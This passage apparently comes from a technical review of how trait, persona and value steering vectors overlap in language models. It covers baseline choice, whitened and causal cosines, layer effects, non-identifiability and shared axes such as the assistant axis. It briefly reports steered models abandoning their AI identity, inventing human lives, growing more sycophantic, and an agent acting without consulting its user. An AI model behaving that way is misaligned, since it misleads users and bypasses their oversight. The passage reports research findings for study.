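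The papers also differ in purpose. Feng and colleagues want to combine traits by adding their directions. This works as long as the sum still raises both traits, which moderate overlap does little to prevent. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim want to change one trait without changing the others. They also base their verdict on the text that steered models produce, so "entangled" describes behaviour as much as angles. Comparing the papers' largest cosines is therefore more reliable than comparing the adjectives they use.

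### Personas

Directions for whole characters tend to overlap more than those for the Big Five. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) measured cosines at a middle layer of two models, using character vectors that Lu and colleagues had released. Each vector is the model's average activation in a role minus its average as the default assistant. Skeptic and Devil's Advocate had a cosine of 0.64 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.71 in Qwen 3 32B, while Peacekeeper and Pacifist had cosines of 0.85 and 0.79.

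These pairs are close in meaning, but closeness in meaning does not reliably predict overlap. In Gemma, Judge had a higher cosine with Peacekeeper (0.65) than with either Skeptic or Devil's Advocate, even though Kelkar and colleagues had grouped those two with Judge as critical roles.

Some of this overlap follows from subtracting the same default from every role. Suppose that all roles differ from the assistant by a common vector c, which represents playing a character at all, and that each role adds something of its own, eᵢ. The role vectors are then c + eᵢ. If c and the eᵢ are perpendicular and equally long, any two roles have a cosine of

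|c|² / (|c|² + |e|²) = 0.5

even though their individual content has nothing in common. A persona cosine of 0.65 is therefore weaker evidence of similarity between two characters than it first appears, although the shared component is real and steering along either vector will add it.

Directions can share a component even when they aren't computed by subtracting a common default. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Zai, Wang and colleagues studied eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of types, the introverted and extroverted forms of thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition. They used the theory only as a convenient list, since it lacks the validation of the Big Five. For each tendency, they contrasted the ten highest- and ten lowest-scoring characters from a set of more than 2,100.

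They also extracted directions for combinations of two tendencies and tried to rebuild each one as a weighted sum of two single-tendency directions. If the directions are perpendicular, rebuilding a combination from an unrelated pair should leave a remainder with a length close to 1. The remainder averaged 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and 0.38 in Gemma 3 4B, so directions for supposedly different tendencies overlapped considerably, especially in Gemma.

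Zai and colleagues plotted the eight directions in two dimensions. The two forms of thinking lay close together, as did the two forms of feeling, and thinking pointed away from feeling. The introverted and extroverted forms of sensing lay opposite each other, as did those of intuition. There were only ten characters at each extreme, so the same characters may have helped define both directions in a close pair, which would make those directions more similar.

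### Values

The highest overlaps are among workplace values. Mittal and colleagues extracted directions for 21 of them, including innovation, confidentiality and integrity, in three models with 3.8 to 7 billion parameters. In their first method, the model answered workplace dilemmas under two prompts, one asking it to uphold every value relevant to the case and the other asking it to violate them all. The average cosine between values was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.91 in Mistral-7B and 0.94 in Phi-3.5-mini. The effective rank was between 1.1 and 1.2 out of 21. Because each dilemma involved several values, different values often shared the same pairs of answers, and every direction was roughly "comply" minus "violate".

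Their second method used two prompts, one with all the relevant values and one with a single value left out. They used a pair of answers only if a judge model found that the first answer complied with the omitted value and the second did not.

| Model | Mean cosine | Mean absolute cosine | Effective rank, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | 0.093 | 16.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.046 | 0.453 | 3.6 |

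Mistral's results were close to Qwen's. Phi's mean cosine is nearly zero only because large positive and negative values cancel. The low overlap in Qwen also needs some caution because only 384 pairs of answers passed the filter, about 18 per value. Noise in such small averages points in random directions, which pulls cosines towards zero.

Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory gives a more specific prediction for personal values. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for 20 of these values and compared their 190 pairwise cosines with those of 20 points spaced evenly around a circle. Using difference of means in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation was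 0.46. A method based on sparse autoencoders reached 0.51. The theory accounts for some of the ordering but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 directions before computing cosines. This removes what the values have in common, so two values can have a negative cosine even if their original directions overlap. Subtracting the average makes the circle easier to see, but the resulting cosines aren't comparable with the 0.94 for workplace values.

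The pattern became clearer in larger models. In the Qwen3.5 family, the correlation rose from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion, and the gap between the average cosines of related and opposed values grew from 0.19 to 0.39. If the directions overlapped because the models had too few dimensions, the pattern should have weakened with size, so the trend favours common ingredients as the explanation. Training the 9-billion-parameter model to follow instructions reduced its correlation from 0.46 to 0.24.

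### Overlap without spillover, and spillover without overlap

Cosines this far above chance show that trait directions share structure at the layer where researchers measured them, but they don't show that one trait drives another. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compares a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, with directions for six personality traits. In Llama 3.2 3B, sycophancy was closest to extraversion, and the paper suggests that extraversion may be a major contributor to it. The paper presents this result as preliminary, with causal experiments to follow.

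Kelkar and colleagues' steering results show why those experiments are necessary. They built a sycophancy direction from about 2,000 labelled questions, and its cosine with every role vector was below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, its cosines with Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge were zero or slightly positive, so steering towards these roles should have left sycophancy unchanged or raised it slightly. Instead, steering towards them reduced sycophancy, on average by 68% as much as steering directly against it at the same strength. Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects.

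High overlap did not reliably predict similar effects either. The Judge and Peacekeeper directions have a cosine of 0.65, but when applied at equal strength in Gemma, Judge lowered the log-odds of a sycophantic answer by 0.56 and Peacekeeper lowered them by 0.05.

Mittal and colleagues also steered towards each of their less overlapping value directions in turn, and divided the average change in the target value by the average absolute change in the other values. Precise control would give a ratio well above 1. The ratio was −0.53 in Qwen, −0.14 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi, so steering towards a value slightly reduced compliance with it on average in Qwen and Mistral. Phi had the best ratio even though its directions overlapped far more than those of the other two models.

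## How extraction method, layer and similarity measure change the overlap

Two teams can measure the same two traits in the same model and get quite different cosines, because each team has to choose what to subtract, which layer to read, what system prompt to use and how to measure the angle. These choices can create overlap between unrelated traits or hide it between related ones.

### The choice of baseline

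Subtracting the same default from two traits can make their directions overlap, as it can with role vectors. Let a be a model's mean activation when it writes anxious answers, b the mean when it writes careless ones, and n the mean when it writes as its default self. Suppose all three vectors have length one and are perpendicular, so a and b don't overlap. The trait directions a − n and b − n then have a dot product of n·n = 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. If n has length m instead, the cosine is m²/(1 + m²), which is 0.2 when m is 0.5 and 0.8 when m is 2.

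Contrasting each trait with its opposite avoids the problem, as long as the opposites differ. If calm answers have mean a′ and careful answers have mean b′, both perpendicular to everything else, then a − a′ and b − b′ have a cosine of 0. Lu and colleagues used this kind of contrast for 240 traits, such as dramatic and acerbic. Kelkar and colleagues instead compared role vectors from the same project after subtracting the default assistant, so the role cosines and trait cosines are on different scales.

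A model trained to be helpful and polite probably gives much the same answers whether a prompt asks it to be harmless, honest or courteous. These opposites of evil, sycophantic and rude would then all be close to the model's default behavior, so the three trait directions would again share a baseline.

Some researchers subtract the average over all their traits, as Abootorabi and colleagues did with 20 values. For k perpendicular vectors of equal length, this gives every pair a cosine of −1/(k − 1). The same two unrelated traits can therefore have any of these cosines:

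| Subtracted from a and b | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The same neutral default, n | 0.5 |
| Two different opposite poles | 0 |
| The average of a, b and n | −0.5 |
| The average of 20 perpendicular traits | −0.05 |

Steering along a − n still moves the activation along b − n, but not along b. The effect on carelessness therefore depends on whether a judge would call an answer careless just because it differs from the default.

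The negative examples also determine what else the direction contains. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) built one direction from answers to biomedical questions, subtracting answers to general instructions to remove generic assistant behaviour. For an "unsafe" direction, they subtracted safe answers from severely harmful ones. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder on differences between matched activations and found refusal-related components in the unsafe direction. Removing those components changed how the steered model behaved. A cosine between the original "unsafe" direction and a "refusal" direction would have reflected those components as well as any relation between the two behaviours.

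Extraction methods also differ in which tokens they use and how they average them. Hiramatsu and colleagues average over all tokens from all answers together, which gives long answers more weight. Others average within each answer first, and Bhandari and colleagues use only the last token.

### Whitened cosine

The ordinary cosine treats a step of a given length as equally large in every direction, but activations vary far more along some directions than others. The whitened cosine corrects for this. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together:

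whitened cos(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √((uᵀΣ⁻¹u)(vᵀΣ⁻¹v))

This is the ordinary cosine after rescaling the space so that activations have equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

Suppose two trait directions are A = (3, 1) and B = (3, −1). Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has length √10, so their raw cosine is 0.8. Suppose also that ordinary activations have a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation (3 and 1), which turns the directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are perpendicular, so the whitened cosine is 0. The traits looked similar only because both have a large component along the coordinate where ordinary activations vary most.

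The whitened cosine depends on the text used to measure the variances. If the variances were 1 and 9 instead, it would be 0.98 for the same two directions.

Whitening changes the assumption about how the model reads trait B, but adding A to an activation still moves it along B. The raw cosine suits a model that reads B along (3, −1), the direction that induces it. The whitened cosine suits a model that reads B along Σ⁻¹B, here (1/3, −1), which has a dot product of zero with A. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for fitting a classifier, uses this adjusted direction. Neither assumption seems to hold for every model. In the forecasts by Ong and colleagues, whitening worked best on two Gemma models and the raw cosine worked best on Qwen2.5-7B.

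Whitening is also hard to do well in thousands of dimensions. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With a few hundred texts, most directions have no measured variance, and the formula would divide by zero. Researchers have to add a small constant to the variances or discard some directions, and either choice affects the cosine.

### The causal inner product

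There is a deeper reason to question the raw cosine. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training need not fix the angles between concepts at all. At its last step, a language model compares a vector λ(x) for the text so far with a vector γ(y) for each possible next token y:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

If we multiply every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A, and every λ(x) by the transpose of A's inverse, the dot products stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions. But if A shrinks the first coordinate to a third of its size, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1). Two models with identical outputs can therefore have cosines of 0.8 and 0 for the same pair of concepts.

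*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same change of coordinates to put texts and tokens into one space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. Cosines are meaningful if only rotated versions of a space count as equivalent, but not if stretched versions do too.

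Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product (a rule for computing dot products) that makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular, which they call a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

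To compute such an inner product, Park and colleagues assume that a randomly drawn vocabulary word's value on one concept is independent of its value on any separable concept. The inner product uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v then satisfies the requirement, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors. This amounts to whitening with the vocabulary instead of with activations. Other solutions exist because the derivation leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among the solutions.

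"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, mostly grammatical ones such as singular and plural. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular under this measure, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, had sizeable overlaps. Raw cosine also did reasonably well, but it made some clear errors. For example, it showed the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapping with many unrelated concepts, an overlap that the causal inner product greatly reduced. In Gemma-2B, raw cosine did not capture the relations between concepts, but the causal inner product did.

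*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. With the same method, words for joy were roughly perpendicular to words for sadness, although opposites should have a negative cosine. Categories of random words, such as toaster, penguin and cactus, gave the same pattern, and so did random token vectors from an untrained model. A whitened cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are independent. Large whitened cosines, like those between verb forms, are harder to explain as an artifact of whitening.

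A true causal inner product can also fail to predict spillover. Nervousness and carelessness are causally separable, since a person can be nervous and careful, or calm and careless. Their cosine would therefore be zero by definition, which predicts no spillover, yet steering towards one raises the other.

The argument about angles is also weaker for trait directions than for tokens. Park and colleagues do not cover the middle layers, where most steering is done. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, and stretching the space would disrupt this step, while rotating it need not. Training may also favour some geometries even though the training objective does not. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows, in a simplified model, that gradient descent can lead to nearly perpendicular directions for independent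 concepts. This would explain why the raw cosine often works, but it does not guarantee that it will.

### The choice of layer

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give a useful example of how layers affect cosines, because all their directions are for the same behaviour and one would expect them to be similar. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, and built directions for mentioning the cue in the written reasoning, one for each of four cues: the opinion of a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a hint about the grader and an unethical tip.

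They first chose a layer for each cue separately, then rebuilt the directions at a common layer.

| Model | Separately chosen layers | Cosines between cues | Common layer | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 3 to 33 | −0.84 to 0.23 | 17 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 7 to 41 | −0.20 to 0.82 | 24 | 0.88 |

Qwen-3.5 9B also had no consistent agreement across separately chosen layers, and a mean cosine of 0.71 at layer 16.

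The change of layer can't explain all of the improvement, because the extraction method changed too. The directions at separate layers came from the models' own answers, while those at the common layer came from template sentences that either acknowledged or ignored the cue. For the Stanford cue, Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods at a single layer. The cosine between the resulting directions was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen, so in the smaller models the method alone could account for much of the disagreement. The templates probably also share some wording, which would raise the cosines at the common layer.

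The separate layers were not well chosen either. Nguyen and colleagues picked the layer where a probe best detected acknowledgement of the cue, but the probes had more dimensions than training examples and overfitted. A direction at layer 3 can be compared with one at layer 33 because both belong to the same residual stream, but the later layer may represent the same behaviour along a different direction, so a low cosine doesn't show that the behaviours differ.

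Layer choice may matter for personas in general. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) found large differences between personas only in the last third of the layers, across several models. Where differences are small, noise makes up more of any direction computed from them. Yet steering usually works best near the middle layers. Ong and colleagues tested which layers reliably changed the target behaviour, then used one layer per model for all behaviours: 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, 22 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B and 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine at the edited layer is the natural choice for predicting an edit's effects, even if personas are easier to separate in later layers.

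### The active persona and the stage of training

Most trait directions come from a model in its default assistant role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, re-extracts them using prompts that make the model play other personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes substantially with the persona, and larger changes are associated with differences in steering effects and probe performance. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee similarly found that the cosine between "liberal" and "good" changed sign with the system prompt. Directions from the default assistant may therefore be less reliable when the model is in another role, and their cosines may be a poor guide to side effects in role-playing applications.

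Directions also change during training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. At each checkpoint, after a judge had removed incoherent or off-target samples, they compared text about a character with the trait to text about a character with the opposite trait.

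Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. At the earliest usable checkpoint, their cosine with the same trait's direction at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, lower than many of the cosines between different traits in the Big Five table. The similarity then rose steadily, fastest early on.

The early directions could still steer the finished chat model, although later ones generally had stronger effects. This could support overlap as a predictor, since the effect grew with the cosine. It also shows that a direction can steer the model even when it is 73 degrees away from the standard one.

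### Many vectors for one trait

If very different vectors can produce the same trait, there may be no single angle between two traits to measure. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument formally. Let J_out be the Jacobian from the edited layer to the model's output scores for every possible next token. For a small step, steering along v changes the output by about α J_out v. If there is a vector v₀ for which J_out v₀ = 0, then

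J_out (v + βv₀) = J_out v

for every number β. All these vectors have the same effect on the output, so observing the model's behaviour cannot identify one of them as the true direction.

The proof assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for a linear approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal the trait, and that steering has some effect. It also assumes that the experimenter intervenes at a single layer and doesn't otherwise restrict the vector. Above all, it requires a v₀ that has no effect on the later layers' output. J_out changes with the text, so the vectors are equivalent everywhere only if the same v₀ has no effect on any prompt. The architecture doesn't guarantee that such a vector exists, because there are usually many more possible tokens than dimensions.

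If one does exist, it can change the overlap greatly. Suppose the directions for traits A and B, v_A and v_B, are perpendicular to each other and to v₀, and all three have length one. Then v_A + v₀ and v_B + v₀ have a cosine of 0.5, as in the shared baseline calculation. Replacing v_B + v₀ with v_B − v₀ changes the cosine to −0.5. Larger multiples of v₀ can bring the cosine arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. The spillover is the same in every case, to first order.

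Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and agreeableness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. However, they had not scaled the steering vectors to length one, so if those were much longer, the addition barely changed their direction.

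Another of their tests used perpendicular vectors of the same length as the original and measured the change in the model's output scores instead of the trait. These vectors changed the scores 85 to 105% as much as the original did in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as much in Llama, so the later layers did not ignore them. Even if the trait stayed the same, something else about the output changed, and it could have been another trait.

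The estimate of how much of activation space has no effect is also doubtful. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably along only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 dimensions, whatever the model. Adding to a direction along which activations rarely vary may also still affect the output. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect.

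A simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion without any v₀. To first order, the effect of steering on trait j is the single number α r_j · (J v). Fixing its value puts one condition on the 4,096 coordinates of v and leaves 4,095 dimensions free. The vectors that meet this condition all move the target trait equally, but they can have very different effects on other traits. This is a worse problem for predicting spillover, because here the choice of vector affects both the cosine and the spillover itself.

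Several experiments support the broader claim that different vectors can steer a trait about equally well:

- Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of extraction prompt in Llama 2 7B Chat. For the same behaviour, they gave vectors with distinct directions and similar overall performance.
- Nguyen and colleagues found that vectors fitted by gradient descent were almost perpendicular to difference-of-means vectors, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value. On one set of questions, all four of their methods raised Gemma-3 12B's rate of acknowledging the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points. In the smaller models, steering had little effect, so the similar results there say little.
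- Venkatesh and Kurapath compared difference of means with the main axis of variation in the activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while the trait scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. These figures compare the two steered models with each other, so a small difference could also mean that neither vector did much.

None of these comparisons measured whether the vectors had the same side effects on other traits.

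A fixed extraction method still gives a definite vector, so non-identifiability doesn't make every cosine arbitrary. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, the ICLR 2026 workshop version of the argument, says that extra assumptions such as sparsity, statistical independence, and consistency across layers or settings can restore uniqueness. The longer paper does not test whether these constraints work in practice. Without them, a cosine depends on the extraction method as well as the two traits, but it can still be a useful predictor if the same method produces the steering vectors.

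### What a comparable figure requires

A paper that reports overlap should give the model and its training stage, the layer, the system prompt and the tokens it averages over. It should also give what it subtracts from each trait, including any average over traits, and how many examples remain after filtering. For a whitened cosine, it should specify the text used to compute the covariance and the treatment of directions with almost no variance. Ong and colleagues report much of this, including the layers. They use difference of means throughout, scale every direction to length one and identify which directions reliably steer the behaviour they are meant to represent. A paper should also include the full table of cosines, not only an average.

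The most useful addition would be a cosine between two estimates of the same trait direction, made from separate halves of the data, because it would show how far noise has pulled the other cosines towards zero. Suppose two estimated directions each have a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that unlimited data would give, and their errors are unrelated. If the true cosine between the traits is 0.6, the measured cosine would be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.38. Repeating the extraction with reworded prompts would also show how much the wording matters. If two versions of the nervousness direction have a cosine of only 0.65 with each other, a cosine of 0.6 between nervousness and carelessness is already close to the highest one could expect to measure.

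## Shared axes that many traits load on

A cosine measures the overlap between two traits, but many pairs may overlap for the same reason. If calm, methodical and diplomatic each have a component along the same direction, all three will overlap, and steering towards any of them will move the model along that direction. An edit's side effects would then depend mainly on the size of its component along the shared direction, and one number per trait could replace a table of cosines.

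### Principal components of roles and traits

Principal component analysis can be used to look for axes that many trait directions share. The first principal component is the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, the second is the perpendicular axis that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A vector's loading on a component measures how far it points along that axis, and the sign shows which way. If 240 trait directions were perpendicular and equally long, each component would account for about 0.4% of the variation, and any four together for about 1.7%.

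Lu and colleagues found far more concentration than that among their 275 roles and 240 traits. For the roles, a judge separated the answers that played the character fully from those in which the model still identified itself as an AI, and each group with at least ten answers yielded its own vector, for a total of 377 to 463 vectors per model. A handful of components accounted for 70% of the variation in most cases:

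| Model | Components for 70%, roles | Components for 70%, traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 7 |

The first role component runs from fantastical characters such as the bard, ghost and leviathan to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. It is nearly the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues found that the roles' loadings on it correlated above 0.92 between each pair of models. The second component was similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89), where it runs from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers, but it was different in Gemma.

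The model's default assistant lies almost at the end of the first component and nearer the middle of the other leading components, so Lu and colleagues read the first component as similarity to the assistant. They also compute an assistant axis, which is the default assistant's mean activation minus the average across roles. At the middle layer, the cosine between the first component and the assistant axis was above 0.71 in every model. They recommend using the assistant axis because the first component may not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest.

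Trait space has a similar first component, with conscientious, methodical and calm traits at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter ones at the other. The loadings correlate above 0.81 between models, though Llama's component runs more from agreeable to antagonistic. Some of the concentration of variation comes from the choice of traits. A list that includes flippant, irreverent and goofy will produce a strong component for what they share, and a list with fewer near-synonyms would spread its variation more evenly across components.

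The assistant axis also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extracted it from Qwen3-32B in 30 other languages. The cosine with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so noise explains little of the difference. Loadings measured in English may therefore predict side effects in Swahili poorly.

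### One axis for the Big Five

The Big Five table from Bhandari and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. With emotional stability in place of neuroticism, the ten cosines are all positive and average 0.39. Let v₁ to v₅ be the five directions, each of length one. The squared length of their sum is

5 + 2 × 10 × 0.39 = 12.8

so the sum has length 3.58. Let s be the direction of length one along this sum. The five cosines with s must add up to 3.58, so they average 0.716. The average of their squares is at least the square of their average:

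(1/5) Σ (vᵢ · s)² ≥ 0.716² = 0.51

A single axis therefore carries at least 51% of the total squared length, compared with 20% if the five directions were perpendicular.

Reversing neuroticism doesn't inflate this figure, because a direction and its opposite have the same squared length along any axis. Reversing this one trait also makes all ten cosines positive. If their signs were random, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance that some choice of traits to reverse would do this.

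In Bhandari and colleagues' own analysis, the first component accounts for 50 to 56% of the variation among the five directions in four models. If they subtracted the average vector first, as is usual, five perpendicular directions would give 25%.

### Splitting a direction into shared and specific parts

Once we have a shared axis s, we can write any trait direction as

vᵢ = aᵢ s + wᵢ

where aᵢ = vᵢ · s is the loading and wᵢ, the specific part, is what remains. Since wᵢ is perpendicular to s, the cosine between two traits splits as well:

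cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = aᵢaⱼ + wᵢ · wⱼ

In the Big Five table, the loadings on s are 0.81 for emotional stability, 0.80 for openness, 0.70 for agreeableness, 0.68 for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness.

| Pair | Cosine | From the shared axis | From the specific parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and openness | 0.682 | 0.542 | 0.140 |
| Stability and agreeableness | 0.554 | 0.568 | −0.014 |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | 0.036 | 0.400 | −0.364 |

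The shared axis accounts for nearly all the overlap between stability and agreeableness, and for most of it between extraversion and openness. Conscientiousness and extraversion also overlap along this axis, but their specific parts oppose each other and cancel most of that overlap, which leaves their cosine in the original table near zero. A cosine near zero can therefore be the sum of two sizeable contributions with opposite signs. If a later layer responded to only one of them, steering would produce a side effect that the cosine doesn't predict.

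Because s is the direction of the five traits' sum, the specific parts must add up to zero, so their dot products must average −0.12 here. A particular pair's dot product is therefore informative only in how far it is from −0.12, rather than from zero.

A large shared part also isn't evidence that the groups behind the directions are meaningful. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) made a similar split for errors on medical questions and found that 88% of each error direction lay along a common "incorrect versus correct" direction. Shuffling the labels among the wrong answers made the error types arbitrary, but the figure was still about 63%.

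### What a shared axis predicts

Steering along vᵢ with strength α moves the activation along vⱼ by α(aᵢaⱼ + wᵢ · wⱼ). If the specific parts wᵢ and wⱼ were orthogonal, only αaᵢaⱼ would remain, and every row of the cross-effect matrix would be the same list of loadings multiplied by a different number. Many traits would shift together, and those with large loadings would shift the most whichever trait was steered. The loadings would also determine the signs, so steering towards calm would raise methodical and lower flippant, while steering towards flippant would lower calm and methodical. Steering a trait with zero loading would have no side effects, and steering other traits would not shift it.

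A shared axis simplifies the cosine prediction but doesn't make it more accurate. The prediction still assumes that later layers pass the change on unaltered and that each trait is read along the direction that induces it.

To test whether the shared axis s causes the spillover, one could steer along s alone, then along each wᵢ alone, and score every trait each time. If it does, steering along s should reproduce the common pattern of side effects, and steering along each wᵢ should produce little of it.

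Any direction with a sizeable cosine with an axis will move the model along it, so this movement alone doesn't show that an edit has a special effect on the axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) controls for this by steering with randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder. It measures how far each one moves the model along an axis from the assistant to other personas. At each later layer, it fits a line that predicts this movement from the direction's cosine with the axis. To show a special effect, a direction of interest has to move the model further than the line predicts.

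### Steering along the assistant axis

Lu and colleagues carried out part of this experiment. They picked 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that models usually play while calling themselves an AI. They then steered the models away from the assistant and asked questions like "Who are you?" All three models became more likely to adopt the role as their identity. Qwen often invented a human life, including a birthplace in São Paulo for an economist. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally. Under stronger steering, the models often shifted to a mystical, theatrical style. The direction clearly has a causal effect on identity and style, but these tests did not measure a list of traits.

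A second experiment comes closer to testing the prediction about traits. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions, which had only been through pretraining. They had the models complete openings such as "I would describe myself as" 400 times at each steering strength, and a judge sorted the traits mentioned into categories. Steering towards the assistant increased mentions of agreeable traits in both models. Mentions of extraverted and neurotic traits fell in Gemma, while mentions of open traits, such as creative and curious, fell in Llama.

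Several traits therefore moved at once, as expected if they share an axis, and the drop in extraversion fits an axis with calm at the assistant end. However, the judge recorded at most three categories per completion, which weakens this evidence because more mentions of kindness left fewer slots for other categories. The results also show that the assistant axis is different from the one in the Big Five table, since moving towards agreeableness and stability along the Big Five axis should raise extraversion and openness, not lower them.

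A character's position on the axis leaves out much of what distinguishes it from other characters. Lu and colleagues note that the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but playing a demon leads to more harmful answers. This difference must come from the parts of the roles that the axis doesn't capture.

Edits can also have a common effect on behaviour without sharing a direction. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered an agent based on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B towards autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. All five directions mainly changed how often the agent acted alone instead of asking the user. Even the deference direction made it ask less and act more. The directions for tool use and risk calibration come from the same layer and are nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.017),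 yet both made the agent ask fewer questions.

This is a serious problem for the idea that common side effects must come from overlap, though two details make it less serious. Steering with the risk direction made the agent ask less, but the agent did nothing else instead. It made no tool call in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% before steering, so the edit may have just disrupted the model. Yap also scores autonomy as asking the user nothing and deference as asking at least once. These scores are opposites by definition, so the scoring itself produces some of the single axis.

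### Removing the shared part

No experiment has yet clearly shown that removing a shared axis from trait directions reduces spillover. The attempts so far mostly show that removal weakens steering. Bhandari and colleagues found that steering became much weaker when they made all five of their directions perpendicular, so they removed only the overlaps above 0.5. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) removed a common component from one type of steering vector, which lowered steering success by 8 to 22 percentage points, but the test didn't measure side effects.

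The split partly explains this drawback. Steering along wᵢ instead of vᵢ moves the activation only 1 − aᵢ² times as far along the original direction. For openness, which has a loading of 0.80, that is 36% as far, or 60% if wᵢ is scaled back up to length one. The traits that load most heavily on the axis should cause the most spillover, and they also lose the most movement along their original directions when the axis is removed.

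Perpendicular directions may not fully prevent interference between traits. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that some remains. For warmth and sycophancy, it attributes this to training examples that show both traits when each was meant to show only one. Hardly any examples were warm without being sycophantic, and changing the angle between the directions cannot make up for that lack.

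Removing a shared axis would also have a limited effect. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured, but roughly half of the significant effects change little when they subtract it.

A gentler option would be to keep the trait direction and hold the model's position on the shared axis steady. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which raises any activation that falls below a set point on the assistant axis back to that point. With well-chosen settings, capping lowered Qwen's and Llama's scores little or not at all on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues didn't combine it with trait steering, so its effect on spillover is unknown.

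### Where a shared axis might come from

People's descriptions of one another may already have this structure. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, using 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. They correlated the scales across 2,000 characters and compared these correlations with those between 385 trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B. The two sets agreed at 0.77, and at 0.71 without near-synonyms.

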